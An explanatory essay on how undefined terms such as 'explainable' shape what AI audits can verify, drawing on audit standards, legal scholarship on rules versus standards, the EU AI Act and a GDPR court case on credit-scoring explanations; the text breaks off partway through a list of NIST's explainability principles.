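# How vague terms like "explainability" shape what AI audits can verify

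## What does an AI audit check, and how do rules differ from standards?

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated expectations. It lets other people hold those responsible to account, and it borrows heavily from the auditing of company accounts. The expectations come from laws, technical standards and companies' own policies, and many simply require a system to be "explainable", "sufficiently transparent" or "adequately tested". These terms are too broad to check directly, so someone has to turn them into specific tests, and the choice of test can largely determine the result.

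A law might require a lender to make the AI model that scores its loan applications "explainable" without defining the term. An auditor could confirm that the lender sends every refused applicant a letter giving the main reasons, and that its engineers can run software that scores how much each input, such as income or missed payments, affected the result. The auditor could also confirm that nobody on the staff can describe how the model combines those inputs. But the auditor could not determine from these facts alone whether the model is explainable, because nothing in the law connects them to that term.

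### The four parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization's general handbook, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. Writers on AI define audits similarly. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes comparing what a product does with clearly stated expectations of it. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a new MIT Press book that defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system.

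An audit has a subject, a criterion, evidence and a conclusion. The subject is whatever the auditor examines, such as a lender's scoring model or the department that runs it. The criterion is the condition the auditor compares the evidence against. Evidence is information such as records, test results and statements, and the conclusion is what the auditor reports after weighing all the findings. ISO counts information as audit evidence only if it is verifiable and relevant to the criteria. Without a criterion, then, the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, and nothing in the lender's files yet counts as evidence in ISO's sense.

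Once somebody supplies a criterion, the same lender passes or fails according to which one they picked:

| Possible criterion | Evidence the auditor would gather | What the auditor could report |
|---|---|---|
| Every refused applicant receives a letter with reasons | A sample of refusals and the matching letters | Fulfilled |
| The reasons in the letter are the ones that drove the score | New runs of the model with those inputs changed | Open until someone runs the test |
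| Staff can describe how the model combines its inputs | Interviews | Not fulfilled |

Accountants have long dealt with this problem when reporting on something other than past financial figures, such as a firm's environmental record. They call this work an assurance engagement and keep "audit" for financial statements, though most people who write about AI call it auditing. They can do it under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which uses customer satisfaction as an example. One evaluator might count the complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after a first purchase. Without suitable criteria, the IAASB warns, "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding".

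An auditor who sees before taking a job that the criteria are unsuitable must raise the matter with the client and, if nothing changes, decline the job as an assurance engagement. An auditor who finds out partway through must consider withdrawing. One who continues must give a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion, or a disclaimer of opinion, which is a statement that the auditor gives no conclusion on the point. If suitable criteria exist for one aspect of the subject, the auditor may report on that aspect alone. For the lender, this could mean a clean report on the refusal letters and no finding on explainability, which a hasty reader might well mistake for approval of both.

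When an auditor reports on compliance, the criterion may be the applicable law itself, according to guidance from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The IAASB lets auditors presume that criteria prescribed by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, but it also excludes vague descriptions of expectations. A bare legal duty to be "explainable" seems to fall under both provisions. Its vagueness probably defeats the presumption, although an auditor whose client wants the audit has some room to argue otherwise. If a statute requires the audit anyway, the auditor may carry it out but may not claim in the report to have followed the IAASB's standard.

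### Who audits, and what they examine

ISO classifies audits by who carries them out. In a first-party, or internal, audit, an organisation examines itself, as when the lender's own risk team tests the model. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when the lender examines the software firm that sold it the model. Independent bodies such as certifiers and public authorities carry out third-party audits.

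Contracted audits, in which the lender pays an outside firm, are harder to classify. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) count them as external only if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, and otherwise as self-assessments. They are affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI and have performed audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, so they know the practice well but also have a stake in how these audits are classified.

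Journalists, academics and campaigners can investigate a product without the company's invitation, often with no more access than an ordinary user. They have uncovered some of the most striking cases of algorithmic bias, though Raji and colleagues note that this work is not conventionally counted as auditing. Internal reviewers tend to judge a product against compliance duties and principles the company wrote for itself, whereas outside critics can start from what the affected people expect.

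*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that assess whole AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied significantly. More than 66% of these audits were concepts or proposals, so the findings describe a young research literature better than they describe commercial practice.

Auditors also differ in what they examine. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes "process audits" from "technology-oriented audits". A process audit of the lender would check who approved the letters, whether anyone tested them before launch and how the lender handles complaints. A technology-oriented audit would feed applications into the model and check the letters against what changes the score. A lender can follow good procedures and still send misleading letters, or be careless and happen to send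 accurate ones.

Lam and colleagues distinguish auditors who test the system directly from those who check the quality of tests the company ran itself. Their own method relies on the company's tests, partly for efficiency and partly because auditors who do the testing may lack the distance to judge it. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. Relying on the company's tests has another drawback when the duty is vague, because the company then chooses the test as well as running it, unless the criterion specifies which test to use.

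*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits of companies building the most capable general-purpose models should examine the organisation as well as the model, since a company can cause harm with a system it never releases. It also separates verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system's properties. An auditor can verify a lender's claim that it sends reasons to everyone it refuses, but can't verify the claim that its model is "explainable" until somebody defines the term.

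### How sure the auditor is

An audit can give reasonable or limited assurance. Under the IAASB text, an auditor who gives reasonable assurance has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a direct opinion, such as that the lender's letters meet the criterion. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors test samples, use judgement and rely on evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive. Limited assurance involves less work, perhaps a smaller sample or more reliance on interviews, and leaves a greater risk of error. The auditor then reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

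An auditor cannot get around a vague duty by giving only limited assurance. According to the IAASB, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and vice versa. A level of assurance expresses how likely the auditor is to be wrong about whether the system meets the criterion, and that likelihood has no clear meaning without a criterion.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the best. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out materially significant deception, though the group considered this not yet feasible in January 2026. The levels grade how far a reader can trust the evidence, and the group says separately that auditors need a meaningful set of safety and security standards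 to audit against.

### Rules and open-ended standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards by how much a command settles in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) contrasts a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. The first is a rule, because lawmakers fix its content before people act. The second is a standard, because a court or agency decides afterwards, case by case, what counts as excessive. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes a rule as a determinate legal result that follows from triggering facts, so a driver who exceeds the limit has committed a violation.

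A rule might require a lender to list in writing the four inputs that lowered an applicant's score most, while "make the model explainable" is an open-ended standard. An auditor checking the rule needs only the facts. Under the standard, the audit usually takes place after the lender has acted but before any court has decided what the standard requires, so the auditor has to report on compliance with a duty whose content does not yet exist.

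Rules and standards differ by degree, and most laws mix the two. Traffic codes commonly set a numerical limit and also require drivers to suit their speed to conditions. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of releases into the water supply. Lawmakers can list the forbidden substances, or they can forbid "hazardous" ones and leave adjudicators to decide later which ones qualify. They can also publish a partial list, or state the factors that will count. A ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a rule if everyone knows that adjudicators will rely on a particular government study of which substances are dangerous. By the same reasoning, "explainable" would work much like a rule if lenders and auditors all knew which test the regulator accepts.

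Kaplow also warns against assuming that open-ended standards draw finer distinctions than rules. Tax codes are fixed in advance, yet they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked to set an appropriate tax. How finely a command distinguishes between cases is separate from when its content is decided. Lawmakers choose between rules and standards largely by weighing the cost of working out that content and who should bear it.

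The word "standard" also has a meaning unrelated to Kaplow's. A technical standard is a document agreed in a standards body that describes how to do or test something. One example is ISO's auditing handbook, which a committee prepared for a federation of national standards bodies and which is voluntary to use. A technical standard can contain exact numbers or very loose language. ISO intends its handbook's guidance to be flexible and wants users to adapt it to the size and maturity of the organisation. So a lender may follow a recognised technical standard on AI without anyone having said what "explainable" requires.

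### Vague, ambiguous and undefined words

Requirements can be unclear in different ways, and each leaves the auditor with a different problem.

An auditor can judge the clear cases of a vague term but can't settle the borderline ones. For example, the European Commission's expert group on AI wrote in its 2019 ethics guidelines that AI decisions should be "explained in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned" (quoted in Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). A plain letter to a refused borrower surely meets this requirement and a printout of the model's internal weights surely doesn't, but a bar chart labelled with the names of database fields could go either way.

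An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. "Third party" is an example from auditing. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call an audit by a hired consultant a third-party audit, while others would not treat it as external oversight because the company pays for it. If a law required a lender to obtain a "third-party audit", two lawyers could disagree about whether the consultant's audit qualified, even if each was certain of the answer. Resolving the disagreement would require choosing a meaning, since more evidence about the consultant wouldn't help.

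Verma and colleagues treat explainability as a key principle underlying the EU's AI Act, but point out that the Act provides no specific guidelines or techniques for achieving it in auditing. They think this leaves ample room for different interpretations and gives people an opportunity to develop and test ways of putting explainability into practice.

These faults can occur separately. A statute can leave "month" undefined without causing confusion, and a definition can itself be vague, as the expert group's phrase about stakeholders shows. The lender's duty has all of them. Nobody has defined "explainable", the word could refer to the whole model or to each decision about an applicant, and under either reading it is unclear how much explanation is enough. An auditor who settles only one of these points still can't say whether the lender complies.

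## What does legal scholarship predict when a requirement is left vague?

When lawmakers require a lender's model to be "explainable" without defining the term, they leave auditors to decide what it means. Legal scholars have studied the effects of vague requirements for decades, mostly with judges, tax collectors and safety inspectors in mind. They disagree about whether vague wording does more good than harm, but they have worked out in some detail who bears the burden, who gains power and how the people bound by it are likely to behave.

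### Deciding now or deciding later

Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules typically cost more to create, while open-ended standards cost more to interpret and apply. In his analysis, lawmakers spend most of the time and money needed to work out what conduct a rule should demand. Under a standard, each person bound by the law has to predict what it will require, often with paid advice, and an adjudicator later has to apply it to what that person did.

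A precise rule is more worthwhile when it will apply to many cases, because lawmakers define it once, whereas everyone else must interpret an open-ended standard again and again. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator needs 2,000 hours to define "explainable" for loan models. Each lender then spends 10 hours checking its own model, instead of the 50 hours it would spend on legal and technical advice without a definition. The definition saves 40 hours per lender, so it saves time overall once there are more than 50 lenders. With 500 lenders, the total is 7,000 hours with the definition and 25,000 without it. With ten lenders, the total is 2,100 hours with the definition and 500 without it.

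The cases also have to resemble one another. If each raises new facts, a regulator who tries to settle everything in advance will spend most of their effort on situations that never come up. Rules therefore work better when cases are frequent and similar, and open-ended standards work better when they are rare and varied. On this reasoning, consumer lending suits a rule about explanations, since lenders refuse large numbers of people for much the same reasons. The most capable general-purpose models suit one less well, because only a few companies build them and each new model may raise different problems.

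People are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out what it requires with little time or expense. A small lender that cannot spare the 50 hours may guess.

Critics often complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Kaplow replies that they are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex open-ended standard, when timing and level of detail are separate choices. A duty to explain loan refusals could take any of four forms:

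| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Content fixed before lenders act** | Every refused applicant gets four reasons | A schedule sets the number and type of reasons by loan size and kind of model |
| **Content decided afterwards** | A court asks only whether the applicant got any reasons | A court weighs the loan, the model and what this applicant could understand |

How well an explainability requirement fits individual cases depends on how detailed the test for it is, while when lenders learn what it demands depends on whether that test is set before or after they act. A legislature that requires "explainable" decisions without defining the word has chosen to have the test set later, but not how detailed it will be. Whoever applies the word may use a cruder test than a regulator would have written, and an auditor with a fixed fee and a deadline has good reason to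 do so.

### What makes a requirement precise

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) divides the precision of government agencies' rules into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares, accessible if people can apply it without excessive effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted.

Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the risk of keeping them on outweighs the cost of replacing them, and could write this in several ways:

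- "No person may pilot a commercial airplane after his sixtieth birthday" is perfectly transparent, but it grounds healthy pilots and may let some dangerous younger ones fly.
- A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems faithful to the aim, but different readers will apply it very differently.
- A set of tables combining age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measures may sort pilots accurately, but it is laborious to use.

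Compromises between vague and precise rules tend to disappoint. A drafter could tell officials to judge "unreasonable risk" by considering age, physical condition, alertness, skill and experience, but Diver points out that such a list adds little when the meaning and weight of each factor are left open. Guidance telling a lender to consider the audience, context and stakes when explaining a decision has the same weakness.

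Wording alone doesn't determine whether a rule is transparent, because a shared understanding could make even "unreasonable risk" or the ban on "hazardous" releases transparent. Diver suggests measuring transparency, congruence and accessibility with an experiment in which researchers give a sample of the rule's audience the same hypothetical cases. Agreement among the answers would measure transparency, agreement with the rulemaker's own answers would measure congruence, and the time people took would measure accessibility. Diver regards these as expensive proxies, but the idea applies well to audits. If ten auditors received the same lender's file and six passed it while four failed it, the verdict on any one lender would depend heavily on which auditor it had hired. If all members of a profession have settled on the same convenient test, their answers can also agree closely with one another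 but poorly with the rulemaker's.

Diver compares versions of a rule by adding up their effects on compliance, the harm from catching too much or too little, and the costs of making and applying the rule. A more transparent rule reduces errors of misapplication, where an official misreads a vague term, but increases errors of misspecification, where the drafter drew the line in the wrong place. Agencies with large caseloads and scattered inspectors tend towards transparent rules, as in workplace safety and tax. Legislatures find it harder to agree on specifics as their membership grows and their members' values diverge, so they tend to favour open wording, especially if a smaller group will fill it in. This probably explains a good deal about how "explainable" gets into a law. Legislators who disagree about what companies should disclose can all vote for the word, which leaves the lender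 and its auditor to settle what it requires.

### Discretion and its limits

Diver treats vagueness mainly as a drawback. Kennedy (1976) also sees it as a transfer of power in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, a study of how American lawyers argue about contracts and other private disputes. A rule requires an official to respond in a fixed way to easily recognised facts, whereas an open-ended standard such as "good faith" or "due care" requires a judge both to find the facts and to assess them against the purpose or value behind the words.

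Kennedy writes that lawyers have long credited rules with giving people the certainty they need to plan and with restraining official arbitrariness, meaning the hidden use of improper criteria, from political bias to corruption. But rules are arbitrary in a different way. If the law sets adulthood at 21 because immature people lack free will, it will exclude some mature 20-year-olds and admit some immature 22-year-olds. A lawmaker who picks the rule has judged that these errors do less damage than letting an official assess each person's free will.

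Open-ended standards have an advantage against people who want to do wrong. A clear rule lets the "bad man" of legal tradition walk the line, coming as close to fraud as the wording allows. If that person can't tell when a judge will call silence fraudulent, honesty is the safer course. Kennedy sets out the usual replies:

- Uncertainty also deters desirable conduct.
- A vague threat that officials seldom carry out may control people less than a mild penalty they are sure to impose.
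- Rules put potential victims on their guard.

A borrower entitled to four written reasons can complain if they get three, but a borrower entitled to an "explainable" decision may not know what to ask for. The specific rule only helps borrowers who know about it, though. Kennedy notes that clear general rules can widen the gap between parties who use the law constantly and parties without lawyers, and most refused borrowers have no lawyer.

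### Following the letter

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes "creative compliance", which means keeping to the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it. The paper draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and on sociologist Doreen McBarnet's work with Christopher Whelan on company accounting.

For example, some financial firms in Britain avoided national insurance, a payroll contribution from both employers and employees, by paying large bonuses in shares that staff could sell at once. The government extended the contribution to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms then started paying in fine wine, which was easy to sell but not traded on a recognised exchange.

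A parent company could use an "orphan subsidiary" to keep borrowing out of its own accounts. The Companies Act 1985 required a parent to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity capital or controlled who sat on its board. To avoid meeting either test, a parent would split the shares of a new company evenly with its bank. Each would appoint half the directors, but the parent's directors would have two votes each and the bank's only one, so the parent won every vote.

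In both cases people used the precise wording to work out how to avoid the rule. A lender that must give each refused applicant four reasons could similarly split one reason into four, or list four that are true but uninformative.

British regulators responded by moving from detailed rules to broad principles. A 1989 Act replaced the old definition of a subsidiary with one based on whether the parent actually dominated the other company. The accounting standard FRS5 required companies to report the substance of their transactions, whatever the legal form. These changes seem to favour vague wording, but an enforcement agency has to contest a company's claim to comply before it can punish anything. McBarnet observes that such claims often succeed because nobody contests them. A favourable audit report would make a challenge even less likely.

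### A firm facing an unknown threshold

The accounts so far don't settle whether a firm that doesn't know what the law requires will do too much or too little. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, showed that it could do either and identified the conditions for each.

A firm chooses how much harm to risk, *x*. It gains B(*x*), and other people lose L(*x*). For a lender, *x* might measure how misleading its refusal letters are, since vaguer letters are cheaper to produce. The best level for society, *x*\*, is where a small increase in *x* adds as much to the firm's gain as to other people's losses, so B′(*x*\*) = L′(*x*\*), where the prime marks the rate of change.

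Suppose the law sets its threshold, *z*, at *x*\* and everybody knows it. A firm at or below the threshold pays nothing, and a firm above it pays for the whole loss. The firm then chooses exactly *x*\*. Now suppose a court will announce *z* only after the firm has acted. Let F(*x*) be the chance that the threshold turns out to lie below *x*, which is the chance that the firm is liable. The firm expects to earn B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*). Differentiating this and putting in *x*\* gives the firm's incentive to do slightly more harm than is best:

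[1 − F(*x*\*)]L′(*x*\*) − F′(*x*\*)L(*x*\*)

The first term, which is always positive, reflects the chance that the firm escapes liability and leaves others to bear the extra harm. The second term has the opposite effect. F′(*x*\*) is how quickly the chance of liability rises as the firm does more harm, so the firm can improve its odds of avoiding all liability by doing slightly less harm. The firm under-complies if the total is positive and over-complies if it is negative.

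To illustrate with made-up numbers, let L(*x*) = *x*² and B(*x*) = 20*x* − *x*². Then *x*\* is 5, where L′ is 10 and L is 25. Let *z* follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Likely threshold | F(5) | F′(5) | Incentive at *x*\* | Harm the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 5, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −5.0 | about 4.6 |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | +1.7 | about 5.3 |
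| Mean 7, standard deviation 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | +8.4 | about 5.8 |

In the top row, the firm knows roughly where the threshold lies, so a little restraint greatly reduces its risk of liability and it over-complies. In the middle row, courts might decide almost anything, so restraint reduces that risk only a little and the firm does more harm than is optimal. Courts are right on average in both rows, but the effects of their errors don't cancel out. Calfee and Craswell prove in an appendix that this can happen even when errors in either direction are equally likely. The push towards harm is strongest in the bottom row, where the firm expects a lenient reading. Raising the expected threshold from 5 to 7 increased the harm by about 1.2, which agrees with their finding that firms generally adjust by less than the full shift in the law.

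How firms respond to a vague requirement depends on the penalty as well as the wording. If a firm in breach pays only for the harm above the threshold, the second term disappears and the firm never over-complies. In the top row, the incentive would change from −5 to +5. Many audits have roughly this kind of penalty, since a company that narrowly fails only has to fix the problem by the next audit. Calfee and Craswell also calculate how large the penalty for barely crossing the threshold must be for the firm to choose *x*\*. In the example, it is about 12.5 in the top row and about 38 in the middle row, compared with 25 if the firm paid for the whole loss. To set this penalty, a regulator would have to know how uncertain firms are. Risk-averse firms are more cautious than others when they must pay for the whole loss.

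### When only the firm knows its costs

Calfee and Craswell assume that the firm can't influence where the threshold falls. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops that assumption. Its main example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold when only the banks know what holding more would cost them.

A regulator that writes a rule has to guess these costs, while one that tells banks to "take due care" can watch what they do, infer their costs and then set a level of care for all of them. Banks that guessed too low then pay to reach that level. If there are many small banks, no single one can affect the level, so their choices can reveal their true costs.

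A numerical example shows how much an open-ended standard can gain. Extra care brings society a benefit of 0.5. It costs some firms 0.1 and others 1, and changing course later costs 0.05. The regulator has no idea what share of firms have low costs. Care costs 0.55 on average, slightly more than its benefit, so the best rule requires nothing and gains nothing. Under the open-ended standard, the regulator requires care only if more than 55% of firms have already taken it, and the average gain is 0.076. The gain falls to 0.046 when the regulator starts with a better idea of the share, so vagueness is more useful when the regulator knows less.

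A single large firm behaves differently because it knows the regulator will respond to what it does. If catching up later would be expensive, the firm does little at the start. The regulator, honestly weighing costs and benefits, then decides that forcing a change isn't worth the expense. Kotowski and colleagues find that when adjustment is costly and the firm's compliance costs are probably low, the regulator does better by committing to a rule beforehand. But at intermediate adjustment costs, an open-ended standard can do better, because a firm with high compliance costs can scale back while one with low costs keeps up its effort.

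A company that has spent heavily on a model nobody can interpret is in a similar position to the single large bank. It can truthfully say that rebuilding the model would be ruinous, and a regulator who decides only then what "explainable" means will be tempted to choose a definition the model already meets. The danger is greater with the most capable AI models than with loan scoring, because so few companies develop them.

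### Why an auditor is not a judge

All these arguments depend on someone with authority eventually saying what the law means. Auditors usually have to report before that happens, and often it never happens. To apply an undefined duty, they therefore have to predict what a court would decide, with no earlier cases to go on.

A court's reading also makes an open-ended standard work more like a rule. Once a judge has decided that a certain kind of letter makes a loan decision explainable, other lenders can rely on the ruling. An auditor's reading binds nobody else, and if the report stays confidential, the next auditor has to interpret the standard from scratch, so the recurring cost that Kaplow describes never falls.

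A litigant can't normally choose the judge, but a company often chooses and pays its auditor. It may also supply the reading of the law that the auditor applies, as some large online platforms did in their European audits. In the worked example, suppose the company can consult three auditors and hire the most lenient. Their readings are independent and unbiased, centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the chosen auditor's approval protected the company completely, it would be liable only if it exceeded all three thresholds. The chance of that at *x*\* is one in eight, and the incentive moves from −5 to about +1.3. The company therefore does more harm than is best, even though nobody is corrupt.

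An auditor's approval does not fully protect a company, and the company knows that a regulator may later reject the auditor's reading of a vague requirement. Professional rules also oblige auditors to refuse unsuitable criteria, so a conscientious auditor may give no opinion at all. Evidence is needed to show how well these checks work in practice.

### Three predictions to test

When lawmakers leave a word undefined, the power to define it should pass to whoever must apply it first. The judge in Kennedy's account holds that power openly, and the parties can appeal. In an audit, the power should pass to the company and its auditor, who may not think of themselves as making law. If so, we would expect to see audited companies writing their own criteria and auditors applying different tests under the same statute. The prediction would fail if regulators or courts defined the term before the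 audits began.

McBarnet found gaming under precise rules and regarded broad principles as part of the solution, but broad principles need an enforcer who will contest a company's claims. Without such an enforcer, a vague requirement should invite more gaming, because the company can pick a reading that its system already satisfies instead of devising a workaround. Evidence of this would be systems that pass their audits but fail the purpose of the requirement. Calfee and Craswell give a reason to expect the opposite in some cases. A company may do more than the law requires if it fears a strict regulator, has a fair idea of what the regulator wants and faces a heavy penalty for falling just short.

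**Vague wording keeps a rule adaptable.** Diver notes that rulemakers can't foresee every circumstance, that amending a rule is expensive, and that society bears losses until the rule is amended. A rule naming one technique for explaining models may become useless when developers change how they build them, while a duty to be "explainable" would still apply. Some scholars therefore propose starting with open wording and adding precision as experience accumulates. The benefit depends on somebody revising the tests used to apply the word. Auditors who keep reusing a checklist from an earlier generation of models would make a vague law as rigid as a precise one, and readers couldn't tell this from the law's text.

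## What do laws and technical standards mean by "explainability"?

An auditor who wants to use "explainable" as a criterion has to decide what must be explained (the whole model, a single decision or the procedure around it), to whom, for what purpose and how well. The answers change the audit because people need different explanations. A rejected loan applicant needs to know the reason for the rejection, while a loan officer needs to know when to distrust the score, and an explanation written for one may be useless to the other.

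The main laws and technical standards settle some of these questions and leave the rest to whoever applies them. Nearly all are weakest on the question of "how well".

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a lender buys its scoring model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

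Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This makes the recipient clear and the purpose fairly clear, but not the required quality. The type and degree of transparency must be "appropriate" for meeting the provider's and deployer's other duties under the Act, so an auditor has to consult those duties to work out what Article 13 requires.

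The word "explain" appears once in the article, in a list of what the instructions for use must contain. Much of the list is easy to audit, such as the provider's contact details, the intended purpose and the expected accuracy. But the instructions have to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". A software firm whose model provides no such information could argue that the item doesn't apply. An auditor who disagreed would have to rely on the phrase "sufficiently transparent".

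The Act's recitals give the reasons for its provisions and guide their interpretation, but they create no duties. Under Recital 72, deployers should be able to understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are. This goes further than the article, since a loan officer could arguably use a score appropriately without knowing how the model works. Recital 27 describes transparency as allowing, among other things, "appropriate traceability and explainability", but defines neither term. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include explainability either, although it includes "deployer" and "instructions for use".

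Recital 27 draws on the 2019 ethics guidelines written by the Commission's expert group. As the EU-funded project PANELFIT reproduces them, those guidelines describe explainability as the ability to explain both a system's technical processes and the related human decisions, such as where to use it. A lender following them would also have to explain why it uses a machine to score applicants, which Article 13 does not require of anyone.

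Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

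Neither of those is the model itself, so on a literal reading a lender could comply without explaining how the model works. It could write that the model's score counted for about half, that a loan officer weighed it against the applicant's payslips, and that existing debts were the deciding factor. That would be enough even if nobody could say how the model had turned those debts into a score.

Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, a purpose the article doesn't state. The recital also describes the right more narrowly, covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, while the article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" it. If a loan officer gives the score a third of the weight, the article covers a refusal but the recital does not. The article is the binding text, but a lender that wanted a smaller audit sample could cite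 the recital.

It isn't clear whether the Article 86 right applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the Article 13 duties to December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The EU did not postpone Article 86, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual that gives credit scoring as an example, told readers to expect that date. But the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender can argue that the right doesn't cover its system until December 2027. If the lender is wrong, it must give applicants explanations more than a year before its software supplier must give it the information needed to write them.

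### How a court gave "meaningful information" some content

An older right comes from the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to certain automated decisions obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, and lawyers argued for years about whether the regulation gave anyone a right to one. Shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, the research programme AlgoSoc judged that the arguments had come to favour such a right. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

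The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's dispute became, by accident, something like Diver's experiment with identical cases, as a series of people had to decide what "meaningful information" required:

- The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from adding anything.
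- The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to disclose more.
- The Federal Administrative Court held in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough for her to understand how it had reached her score.
- The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, found that the company had met its duty, although it had added nothing since.
- An expert working for a second court listed the minimum as CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months on either side of CK's, so that she could check the account.

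The information the company gave CK also conflicted with the actual assessment. It showed her to have very good credit standing, while the assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. However clear the company's account was, it seems to have described a different assessment. The second court, the Administrative Court in Vienna, asked the Court of Justice in 2022 what the phrase required. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, nearly seven years after the GDPR began to apply.

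The Court of Justice started with the wording. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words closer to "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then looked at the context, particularly Article 12, which requires companies to provide information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Lastly, it considered the purpose. People have a right to contest an automated decision and to give their point of view, and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

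The Court concluded that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain the processing even if it is complex. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how much changes in CK's data would have altered the result. If the actual assessment differed from the one the company reported, the company had to explain the difference.

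A company that wants to protect trade secrets must still give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule denying access wherever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

An auditor now has two clear failures and one probable pass to work from, far more than the phrase alone provided. Several points remain open, including how much a "what if" explanation must contain. If a model has forty inputs, dozens of different changes may have reversed a refusal, and a company free to choose among them could report the least embarrassing one.

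The judgment also supports a less demanding reading, because one passage requires the explanation to let people understand which of their data the company used. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) distinguishes explanations that identify the attributes behind a decision from those that show how the system used them. A list of data items only identifies the attributes. The Court's phrase about "procedure and principles" seems to require the second kind of explanation, but a company could cite the less demanding passage to its auditor. The judgment also does not specify whether an explanation must be intelligible to the particular person or to an average one, or how to check this.

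The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice replied that people can check their own data under another part of Article 15, but it did not give CK a way to check the explanation itself. Yet the words "actually applied" make faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what drove the output, part of the legal requirement. An authority or auditor with access to the formula could test for faithfulness, but the person entitled to the explanation could not. Busuioc et al. (2023) had argued in *Reclaiming transparency* that disclosure is necessary for accountability, though not sufficient. CK's case supports this, since she could not have used the formula as an explanation, but someone would need it to check one.

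### NIST and ISO definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement institute, has published voluntary guidance that goes into more detail than either EU law. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that systems meant to be explainable should follow four principles:

- **Explanation.** The system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
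- **Meaningful.** The intended recipients understand the explanation.
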